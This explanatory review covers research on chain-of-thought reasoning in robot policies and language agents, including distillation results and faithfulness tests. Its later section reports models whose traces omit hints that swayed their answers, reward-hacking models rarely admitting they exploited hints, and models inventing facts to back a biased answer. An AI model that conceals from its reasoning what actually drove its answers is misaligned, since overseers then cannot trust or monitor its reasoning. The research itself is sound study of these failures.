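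Object boxes were the most harmful after training on Bridge. The benchmark's labels come from a simulator that records every object's position, but the Bridge boxes come from an object detector. The detector's boxes shift between nearly identical frames, so the model is trained on inconsistent answers. The researchers call this "CoT contamination".

Dropout reduced the loss from 6.1 points to 1.0. It left half of the training examples with an empty trace, so the model saw fewer bad labels and learned to choose actions without depending on them. The researchers also reduced the label noise itself by labelling boxes only on selected frames and leaving out doubtful ones.

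### Why more traces made some robots worse

Adding labelled data to a trace-then-action model helped slightly at first but eventually hurt it. Training on Bridge alone raised scores by about a point on most tests. After the researchers added three more collections, the model scored 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on the different parts of VLABench than it did with no such training, even with dropout.

They blame the way errors spread. The model uses its trace to choose its action, so a misplaced box or a wrong movement early on can make everything after it wrong. Using more collections also made the traces vary more in length and quality.

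Their own model, ERVLA, avoids this by not writing a trace when it controls the robot. A vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and a second network turns its hidden states into smooth movements. During training, half of the examples include traces. An extra branch makes the vision-language model propose five possible movements and estimate how far each is from the correct one. ERVLA improved steadily as the researchers added labelled data.

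LIBERO-Plus changes the camera angle, lighting, starting position and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. ERVLA succeeded on it 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without traces. Success rose most when the robot's starting position changed, from 43.2% to 75.3%. On VLABench, training with traces raised the average from 40.9% to 53.2%.

Learning from traces wasn't enough by itself, though. Without the branch that proposes movements, the model still learned from traces but scored only 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus. To benefit from the traces, it also needed training that connected its hidden states to actions, which is consistent with the poor results of co-training in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

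The researchers also tested ERVLA on a real robot, using tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The table gives success rates for ERVLA, for embodied chain of thought with a written trace, and for π0.5, a strong policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Tier | Example | Written trace | π0.5 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Put the blue toy car in the drawer | 60% | 97% | 96% |
| Distractors | The same, with other toy cars on the table | 18% | 45% | 44% |
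| Semantic | Put away the object that is not a fruit | 10% | 31% | 42% |
| Long-horizon | Put all the fruits in the lower drawer | 6% | 35% | 38% |

Each tier had five instructions and five attempts at each, so one attempt is worth about four points. ERVLA's 11-point lead on indirect instructions amounts to about three attempts, and its lead on long tasks is less than one attempt. ERVLA got further through the long tasks before failing, with an average progress score of 55 against 38 for π0.5. But π0.5 also learned from reasoning data, so the comparison is between two ways of using such data and can't show how much the traces contributed.

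### Changing only what the action can see

The ERVLA experiments changed several things at once. The trace-then-action models produced movements as tokens, while ERVLA produced continuous movements, so the trace may not have been the only problem. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *TacitVLA* and offer a more controlled comparison.

Three versions of a robot had the same design and learned from the same data. Two learned to write the same reasoning traces, and the third learned without traces. In one of the first two, the network that produces movements could read the trace. In the other, TacitVLA, a mask hid the trace from that network, so the robot could move without writing it first.

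On LIBERO-Plus, the robot with no reasoning scored 67.6%, the one that read its trace scored 73.5%, and TacitVLA scored 72.9%. TacitVLA was ready to move after 147 milliseconds, compared with 495 for the robot that wrote its trace first. Each batch of movements lasts 250 milliseconds, so of the two, only TacitVLA could have the next batch ready in time. As with ERVLA, the traces helped most when the robot started from an unfamiliar position.

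This is good evidence that learning to write the trace can be enough, but it doesn't quite show that actions never need to follow a trace in training. TacitVLA's vision-language model also learned to predict a rough version of each movement as tokens. These tokens came after the trace, so the model could use the trace to predict them. That may be why hiding the trace did so little harm here, while co-training helped so little in Chen and colleagues' study.

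Lu and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated self-driving car. The car scored 46.4% overall with no reasoning, 52.3% when it read its trace and 52.5% with TacitVLA. It was safer when it read its trace. It then caused a collision in 5.5% of runs, compared with 6.7% with TacitVLA and 6.9% with no reasoning, and drove 1.01 kilometres per collision or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 in both other cases. These differences are small, but a developer of self-driving cars would want to investigate them before removing the trace.

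Some designs keep the intermediate reasoning but don't write it as text. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) compresses long reasoning traces into a short series of hidden states, from which the robot acts. A separate component can translate these states into words, but its descriptions are sometimes plausible but wrong, and they don't affect the robot's movement. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) also uses hidden "thoughts", on the grounds that one sentence may cover many separate movements and so gives little guidance about the next. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning only in training, to bring the robot's hidden states closer to a numerical summary of the reasoning text.

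### When the robot still has to write

A camera image can't show everything a robot needs to know. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the robot must press a button a certain number of times, but the button looks the same after two presses as after three. The robot with no reasoning succeeded 7.7% of the time. With a written list of completed steps, the robot that read its trace before moving reached 73.3%, and TacitVLA reached 74.3%.

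TacitVLA writes each entry while the arm is moving and reads it before the next movement, so the robot needed the text as a record but didn't have to pause while writing it. On three other tasks from the same benchmark, the record made almost no difference.

*R^3* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger need for reasoning while the robot acts. The robot pushes blocks around a table to form patterns, such as a V made of three particular blocks. A vision-language model looks at the scene, reasons freely in writing and gives a short instruction, such as "move the red block left", which a separate, fixed policy carries out. The vision-language model first learned from traces written by Gemini, then improved through reinforcement learning.

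In these traces, the model describes the scene, compares possible next moves and checks whether its last move worked. To test whether the model needed the traces, Wu and colleagues cut them short or removed them after training. They also trained other models first on the same kind of traces and then on instructions alone, so that these models learned to act without writing a trace.

| Task | Full trace | First 50 tokens | Trace removed | Trained on traces, then on instructions alone |
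|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a V | 69.2% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 43.4% |
| Group blocks | 65.8% | 53.1% | 39.8% | 65.9% |
| Diagonal line (new task) | 30.9% | 24.2% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Clear half the table (new task) | 74.5% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the trace lowered performance by 49 points on the V and 26 on grouping blocks. Part of this loss arises because the model hadn't practised acting without a trace, and the reinforcement learning even penalised very short replies. The last column gives a fairer comparison because it shows a model that had learned to act directly. On grouping, that model did as well as the one with a full trace, so the 26-point loss is weak evidence that the task requires reasoning. On the V, it recovered about half of the loss but remained 26 points below the model with a full trace.

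The models in the last column had no reinforcement learning, which could explain some of that remaining gap. But the reasoning model also beat them on all five new tasks, and cutting its trace from 100 tokens to 50 lowered its score on the V from 59.4% to 26.6%, so it seems to have been using the text to work something out.

Together, these experiments suggest that a reasoning trace works mainly as a training signal when it describes what the robot can already see and the objects and movements are familiar. Learning to write "the pot is to the right" trains the model to locate the pot, and it can still do so without writing the sentence. The robot is more likely to need to write out its reasoning while acting when an object is unfamiliar, or when it has to remember something no longer visible or compare several possible next steps.

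The case for writing out reasoning is clearest for memory, because the button-pressing robot had no other record of the count. The case is less certain for choosing the next step. Wu and colleagues did not test a version trained with reasoning dropout, the method that preserved the most skill on LIBERO-90. A robot with enough practice at acting directly might therefore learn to make the V without writing first.

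## What do language agents keep when they act without their reasoning?

A language agent usually has more information than a robot with a camera image, because its prompt includes a written record of what it has done and seen so far. That record may make the next step obvious. If the last entries show the household agent picking up a dirty mug and going to the sink, it hardly needs a reasoning trace to decide to wash the mug. Training an agent on traces could therefore improve either its ability to work out the next action in writing or its ability to read it straight from the prompt.

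Liu and colleagues tried to find out which one improves. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to write a trace before every action, using successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as examples. The tasks came from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary-school science) and BFCL (a test of calling software functions).

During training, they saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, and had every checkpoint act in two ways. In one, it reasoned and then acted, as in training. In the other, the software began the reply with the tag that opens an action. Reasoning belongs before this tag, so the model had to give a command without writing any.

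### Direct and reasoned actions improve together

On examples held back from training, both kinds of action matched the reference more often as training went on, and the two curves rose in parallel. The direct and reasoned actions also agreed with each other more often. Liu and colleagues then ran the agents through whole unseen tasks, with and without traces. The agents that wrote traces did better throughout, but their lead stayed about the same. GPT-5.4 also compared the two actions for the same situation, and it preferred the reasoned one at a steady rate across checkpoints. (In a check of 100 of these verdicts, people agreed with 93%.)

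The models improved at acting directly even though they were never trained to do so. Much of what they gained from training on reasoning traces therefore didn't depend on writing out their reasoning.

The reasoning's contribution can change even when its lead over direct action stays steady. Suppose direct actions succeed on 50% of tasks early in training and 80% later, while reasoned actions go from 60% to 90%. The lead is ten points both times, but reasoning prevents a fifth of the direct agent's failures at first and half of them later. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the models' underlying reasoning ability improves.

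### Giving the agent a trace from another situation

Their next test put the prompt and the trace in conflict. They took a trace that had led to a different action in another situation, inserted all or part of it into the reply as if the model had written it, and added the action tag. For example, the prompt might place the household agent at the sink with a dirty mug, while the trace is about opening a fridge. The agent can then act on either the prompt or the trace.

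Later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. This happened in all three environments, and in ALFWorld it was clearest when the inserted part was short. The models also kept that action more often on types of task they had not seen in training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training makes agents rely more on the prompt. But a better agent might also be better at ignoring reasoning that makes no sense where it is. The ALFWorld prompt lists the actions available at that moment, and a trace from another room may recommend one that isn't on the list. Rejecting such a trace is good judgement, and it doesn't show that the agent would also ignore a sensible trace of its own. (Other ways of editing traces, covered in the next section, avoid some of this problem.)

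*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar transplant in which the action mostly followed the reasoning. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the one that matched the prompt. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough for this effect.

The two results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues tracked how the balance between relying on the prompt and relying on the trace shifted during training, while the other test measured the balance itself. An agent can come to rely more on its prompt and still follow its trace most of the time.

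### Why training might favour the prompt

To predict a token, a transformer gives each earlier position an attention weight and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. During training, the correction that reaches each position depends on the same weight:

∂L_t / ∂v_i = α_t,i · δ_t

L_t is the model's error on action token t, v_i is the information from position i, and α_t,i is the attention weight on that position. δ_t measures how the error changes with the combined result. If most of the attention goes to the prompt, most of the correction along this route does too.

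Liu and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the attention went to the prompt when the models chose an action. They also measured the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network. The prompt accounted for about 73% of the gradient in ALFWorld, 77% to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% in BFCL.

These are totals, and agent prompts are much longer than the traces. A prompt four times as long as the trace would receive 80% of the attention if the model spread its attention evenly. Liu and colleagues accept that length explains part of the result, but argue that it can't explain all of it, because more than half of the positions with the highest attention are also in the prompt. This is weak support, since most positions picked at random would be in the prompt too. The figures are consistent with long prompts receiving most of the training signal, but they don't show that a word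 in the prompt matters more than a word in the trace.

By contrast, on maths, medical and science questions, which had short prompts, direct and reasoned answers did not agree more as training went on. This fits an explanation based on prompt length, although exam questions differ from household chores in many other ways.

### Training on the trace but not the action

If training on the actions strengthens the shortcut from the prompt, training on fewer of them should weaken it. Liu and colleagues left the action tokens out of the loss for a random 30% of examples. On those examples, the model was still trained to write the trace and open the action tag, but not to produce the correct command.

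When they applied this to reinforcement learning with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, success rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds of task, depending on the model and environment, and by 0 to 4 points on familiar ones. The advantage of acting with reasoning over acting directly generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed. Later checkpoints also no longer became more resistant to substituted reasoning traces.

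This is better evidence than the attention figures because the experimenters changed the training signal. But the models may simply have overfitted less because they trained on fewer actions. The amount of masking also made little difference. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 60% and 63% on ALFWorld whether the researchers masked 10% of the examples or 70%.

### Learning from actions, then reasoning

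Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, reversed the arrangement by training agents without reasoning traces and testing them with reasoning switched on. They did this because the companies behind the strongest closed models hide the full traces, so anyone distilling such a model has only its actions and perhaps a summary of its reasoning.

Their students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, could already reason well about single questions but were poor at long tasks. The main teacher was Qwen3.6-27B. In the first benchmark, AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate everyday apps, for instance to find which of the artists a user follows on Spotify has the most followers. In the second, SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix 500 reported problems in real software projects.

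The researchers prepared the teacher's runs in three ways. The first kept the full reasoning trace before each action. The second left the reasoning block empty and went straight to the action. The third also left the block empty, but followed it with a "CoT-proxy", a summary of the teacher's reasoning in at most two sentences, before the action. In the second and third versions, the empty block stayed in the text but was excluded from the loss, so the student never learned to produce one itself.

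To protect the student's existing abilities, they mixed in some of its own earlier replies to maths and chat prompts. The loss was

L = − (1/N_t) Σ log p(y_i | h_i) + (1/N_r) Σ D_KL( p_init(· | h_i) ‖ p(· | h_i) )

The first sum covers the N_t tokens the student should learn from the teacher, where y_i is the correct token and h_i is the text before it. The second covers the N_r tokens of the student's earlier replies and penalises the student for moving away from p_init, its predictions before training.

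All the students in this table reasoned before acting when tested.

| Training examples | Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Full traces and actions | 29.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Summaries and actions | 34.5% | 29.8% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

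Training on actions alone improved the students in every column, even though they were trained with an empty reasoning block and tested with reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues call this cross-format transfer. Adding summaries gave the highest score in every column, but the lead over full traces is statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench. On AppWorld, the difference between 34.5% and 29.2% could be due to chance.

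The students mostly kept their own way of reasoning. On AppWorld, Qwen3-4B opened its early traces with "Okay" before training and still did after training on actions alone. After training on full traces, it usually opened them with "The user wants", as the teacher did. The student trained on summaries never wrote one in its AppWorld runs. In its training data, summaries always followed an empty reasoning block, but in these runs the block contained reasoning.

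The content of the summaries mattered. When the researchers shuffled them between steps, Qwen3-4B scored 23.0% on AppWorld and 3.7% on SWE-bench. But, like the post-hoc rationales in earlier sections, the summaries didn't have to come from the teacher's actual reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 29.0% on AppWorld with explanations from a model that saw the task, the latest observation and the chosen action, but not the reasoning.

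Something similar happened in maths when *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with its reasoning block left empty. The model learned to check its work in the visible reply, and later checked more inside the reasoning block too. Harmful behaviour can also transfer between formats, which a later section discusses.

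### What the trained agent loses without reasoning

Kopiczko and colleagues also tested how much of Qwen3-32B's new skill depended on its reasoning. With thinking turned off, the SWE-bench score of the student trained on summaries fell from 21.7% to 5.1%. The original model's score fell only from 5.8% to 4.2%, but it was already too low to fall much further.

Almost the entire gain from training disappeared when the agents acted without their reasoning. The advantage of reasoning grew from 1.6 points before training to 16.6 after it, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it stayed flat.

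An unfamiliar format can't easily explain the drop. The researchers turned thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning block, and the student had been trained with the same empty block before every summary and action. It still failed in this format, although it succeeded with thinking turned on, which it hadn't practised.

The student may have learned which action to take once it has reached a conclusion. The summary supplied that conclusion in training, and the student's own reasoning supplies it in use. This is a guess, and the result covers one student on one benchmark. The researchers didn't run the same test on the students trained on full traces or on actions alone.

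### Removing traces from a web agent's training

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) also compared training with and without traces. They trained a student model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use websites by giving it 2,322 successful runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They tested it on 381 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of sites such as a forum, a shop and a map.

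| Reasoning in the training examples | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% |
| Full traces | 41.5% |
| No traces | 33.6% |
| Each block of reasoning cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each block of reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Removing the reasoning traces lowered the student's score by 7.9 points. Without them, the student beat the untrained model by only 2.6 points, or about ten tasks, which could be chance. So most of the benefit of the teacher's runs seems to have depended on the reasoning in them.

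Cutting the traces short was worse than removing them. The reasoning blocks averaged about 1,000 characters, so shortening cut many of them off mid-thought. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to break off its own reasoning too. Removing the end of a trace also worked badly in Deng and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

Giving the teacher, Gemini, a larger thinking budget didn't help either. Its visible traces didn't get longer, and a student trained on them scored only 24.4%. Lù and Reddy suspect that more of Gemini's reasoning was hidden and that the visible traces contained less of what the student needed.

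Lù and Reddy don't report whether the student trained without traces still reasoned during the test. If it didn't, the 7.9-point loss would combine the effect of training without traces with the effect of not writing them during the test.

### When training on answers stops the reasoning

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry examples that had no separate reasoning traces. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete trace before its answer. They counted empty, missing or cut-off traces as failures and did not judge whether the reasoning was good.

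In this table, the first figure in each cell is for chemistry and the second for school maths (GSM8K).

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Empty block left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73%, 98% | 0%, 60% | 81%, 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57%, 94% | 0%, 59% | 62%, 100% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73%, 100% | 0%, 99% | 75%, 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84%, 100% | 59%, 45% | 62%, 69% |

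Three of the models stopped writing complete traces for chemistry altogether. Their chemistry scores still went up. Qwen3-8B rose from 29% to 54%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. (The training answers included an explanation, so the models could still do some working in the visible reply.)

The cause in Qwen3-8B is that its standard format represents missing reasoning as an empty block, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that block. Leaving the block out of the loss prevents this, while the model still learns the answer that follows. Kopiczko and colleagues left their empty blocks out of the loss too, which may be one reason their students kept reasoning. They also mixed in the student's own earlier replies.

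Masking isn't a complete remedy. Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry with it, scoring 43% instead of 54%. The table also overstates masking's effect on some models, because the standard format for the last three models has no reasoning block. When Twist and colleagues added an empty block for Llama-R1-8B and kept it in the loss, the model wrote complete traces for 71% of chemistry questions, more than with masking. Olmo-3-7B also did better on school maths that way, at 80%. Masking clearly helped only Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B.

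On school maths, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model left its reasoning trace empty in 22% of replies and unfinished in another 18%. When it wrote a complete trace, it was still right 98% of the time. If the unfinished replies earned no credit, those with empty traces must have been right more than 90% of the time, and most of the lost accuracy would come from the unfinished traces rather than the empty ones.

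In a more extreme case, *OraclePhys* (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about structural mechanics directly. When asked to think after this training, the model hit the token limit every time without ending its trace. Training on another 4,000 examples with short traces fixed this, but the model's score with thinking off fell from 0.75 to 0.67 on 150 problems. Turning thinking back on then did not clearly improve the score.

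### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most sharply over the gap, which stayed flat in the first study and grew tenfold in the second. The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Liu and colleagues | Kopiczko and colleagues, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run allowed | 15 or 30 steps | 75 steps |
| Possible actions | Often listed in the prompt | Shell commands the agent must write |
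| Training examples | Full trace, then action | Short summary, then action |
| How reasoning was switched off | Reply begins with the action tag | Reply begins with an empty reasoning block |
| Reasoning from earlier steps | Left out of the household and science prompts | Kept when thinking is on |

**The way the researchers switched off the reasoning** is an unlikely explanation, at least in its simplest form. The action tag is the stricter method, and Liu and colleagues' models had never practised acting without a reasoning trace, both of which should have made their gap larger.

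The earlier traces are a more plausible cause. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) considers an agent that skips its reasoning at one step but can still read what it wrote at previous steps. The SWE-bench agent with thinking off never wrote any such notes. The reasoning agent took 48 replies on average to fix a bug, and over that many replies a note about what it had already ruled out could be as useful as fresh reasoning. The button-pressing robot needed its written count in much the same way. Liu and colleagues' household and science agents could read only past actions and observations in either mode, so they lost no notes when reasoning was switched off. Neither experiment separates the value of old notes from the value of new reasoning.

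**Task length** could turn a small difference per step into a large one. Suppose a reasoning agent gets 98% of its steps right, a direct agent gets 95%, and one mistake ruins the task. They would succeed 74% and 46% of the time over 15 steps, and 38% and 9% of the time over 48. But real agents can recover from mistakes, and Kopiczko and colleagues didn't switch off thinking on the shorter AppWorld tasks, so their data can't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the difficulty of each step.

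*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on how far the prompt fixes an agent's next action. It tested whether agents' decisions to move a file depended on whether their history showed the file as locked. In one version the lock changed partway through, so the agent had to update what it had read earlier. When it acted without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the old information, moving the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and in only 4 where it was now unlocked. When the agent had a reasoning trace, its action depended strongly on the trace's content.

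A direct agent may therefore do well when the record states what it needs and badly when it must infer that from several entries. Household tasks that list the available actions are closer to the first case, and debugging is closer to the second. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but the file test is small, and nobody has varied the same factor in ALFWorld or SWE-bench.

**What the models trained on** is the only one of the four factors researchers changed while keeping the task the same. Liu and colleagues widened the gap in two environments by masking some of the actions. Twist and colleagues preserved or destroyed Qwen3-8B's traces by changing whether an empty block counted in the loss. Training examples clearly affect how much an agent depends on its reasoning, but neither experiment shows that they caused the 16.6-point gap on SWE-bench. Testing Kopiczko and colleagues'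 full-trace student with thinking off would help identify the cause. If its score also fell to about 5%, the summaries would not be responsible, and task length or difficulty would be a more likely explanation.

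## How do researchers test whether a written trace drives the answer?

To test whether a written trace drives the answer, researchers change something in the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer. If an agent only does worse with its reasoning switched off, writing the reasoning must have helped, but that doesn't show that the written steps are the ones that led to its actions.

### The parts of faithfulness

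Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into three parts. The steps must be sound, meaning they follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. They must cause the answer, so that reversing a step would change the conclusion. They must also be complete, leaving out nothing that mattered.

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Now suppose someone adds a false line to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The trace is unsound, because the sum is wrong, and incomplete, because it leaves out the source of the error.

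A trace can also pass one part and fail another. *Correct but Incomplete CoT Explanations* describes an experiment that added a key fact to each problem. The models often used the fact to get the right answer but left it out of their explanations, and people who checked these explanations still found many of them logically sound. The opposite happens when a model wrongly writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses the correct value of 13 cm in the next line without mentioning the correction, and gets the right answer.

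A model can also reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues stopped treating soundness as a strict requirement when they revised *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* in 2026. They also estimated that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

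### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint tests to find influences that the trace leaves out. They ask the model a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with one that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete trace should mention the hint.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, arranging the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

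In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which write long reasoning traces, by adding six kinds of hint to exam and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

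In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in more than 10,000 cases. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little connection to model size.

Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the traces in which it found none. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

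| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

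The results of the phrase search and Sonnet differ most for traces involving the professor. The phrase search counts nearly all of these traces as mentioning the professor, because it includes any trace with words such as "the professor believes", even if the model then gives other reasons for its choice. Sonnet classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion.

How often a model acknowledges hints depends on the test's design as well as its scoring. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 75% in Young's. Young's test used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. In another test, on logic puzzles, R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how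 faithful a model is in general.

Young also searched the traces and the final replies separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one option, so the reply needed little explanation. In either case, a user who sees only the reply misses most mentions of the hint.

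### Does an omission make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace has to compress a lot of computation into a few sentences, so it can leave out an influence and still describe the rest accurately.

In one study of three small models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, which matches earlier findings. The researchers then replaced each of these traces with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of the settings they tried, and 60% of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had affected it even though it didn't mention the hint.

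To measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace, they swapped traces between the two versions of a question. Let x be the original question and x_h the question with the hint. The model writes trace c for the first and c_h for the second, and p is its probability of giving the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

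Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but using the trace the model wrote with it raises the probability from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the trace.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and dataset tested, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when the answer was in the metadata, where the model could copy it. So the traces often influenced the answer, but a reader couldn't have learned from them why the argument favoured B.

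Whether such a trace counts as complete depends on the definition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace as complete if, once you know the trace, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here P is the prompt, A is the answer, C is the trace, and I measures the information that P and A share once C is known. A hint that affects the answer only through the trace satisfies this condition, whether or not the trace mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues would call a trace that omits the hint incomplete, which seems the more useful standard for catching bad influences.

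Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. When Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote 16 traces for a question with the professor hint, at least one trace mentioned the hint about 90% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with the less obvious hints. Someone who reads only one trace would also probably miss a mention that appears in just one of 16. The model they used to detect mentions missed more than two-thirds of them, but the dots test gave similar results when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

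### Contradictions on ordinary questions

People don't normally put a secret answer key in a question, so hint tests may not reflect everyday use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, in separate conversations, and checked whether the answers were consistent.

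One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. In one trace, it explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade a reader who saw only that trace, but the model didn't apply either rule consistently.

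Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points. The errors also had to match a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of the pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%.

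That is much better than Sonnet's 25% acknowledgement rate in the hint test, but the two figures have different denominators. The hint test rate covers only questions on which the hint swayed the model, while the contradiction test rate covers every pair. The contradiction test also detects a bias only if it is strong enough to reverse many of the answers.

The contradictions could also arise from faithful reasoning, because changing the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls and reasons from. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because models often changed the facts in a way that supported their usual answer, for instance by giving two release dates for the same film. They also found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, a kind of evidence covered in the next section. They acknowledge that they haven't definitively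 established whether the answer or the argument came first.

### Editing the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace to test whether it has any effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic. They replaced traces with dots, cut them short, reworded them and inserted mistakes.

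In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its trace to 20% and had it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The written step clearly affected its answer.

The table shows how often an edit changed the answer, averaged over all the places in the trace where the researchers could make it. It also shows how much the model's accuracy depended on having a trace.

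| Task | Changed by cutting the trace short | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model mostly gave the same answer whatever the trace contained. On logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the model relies on the trace. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

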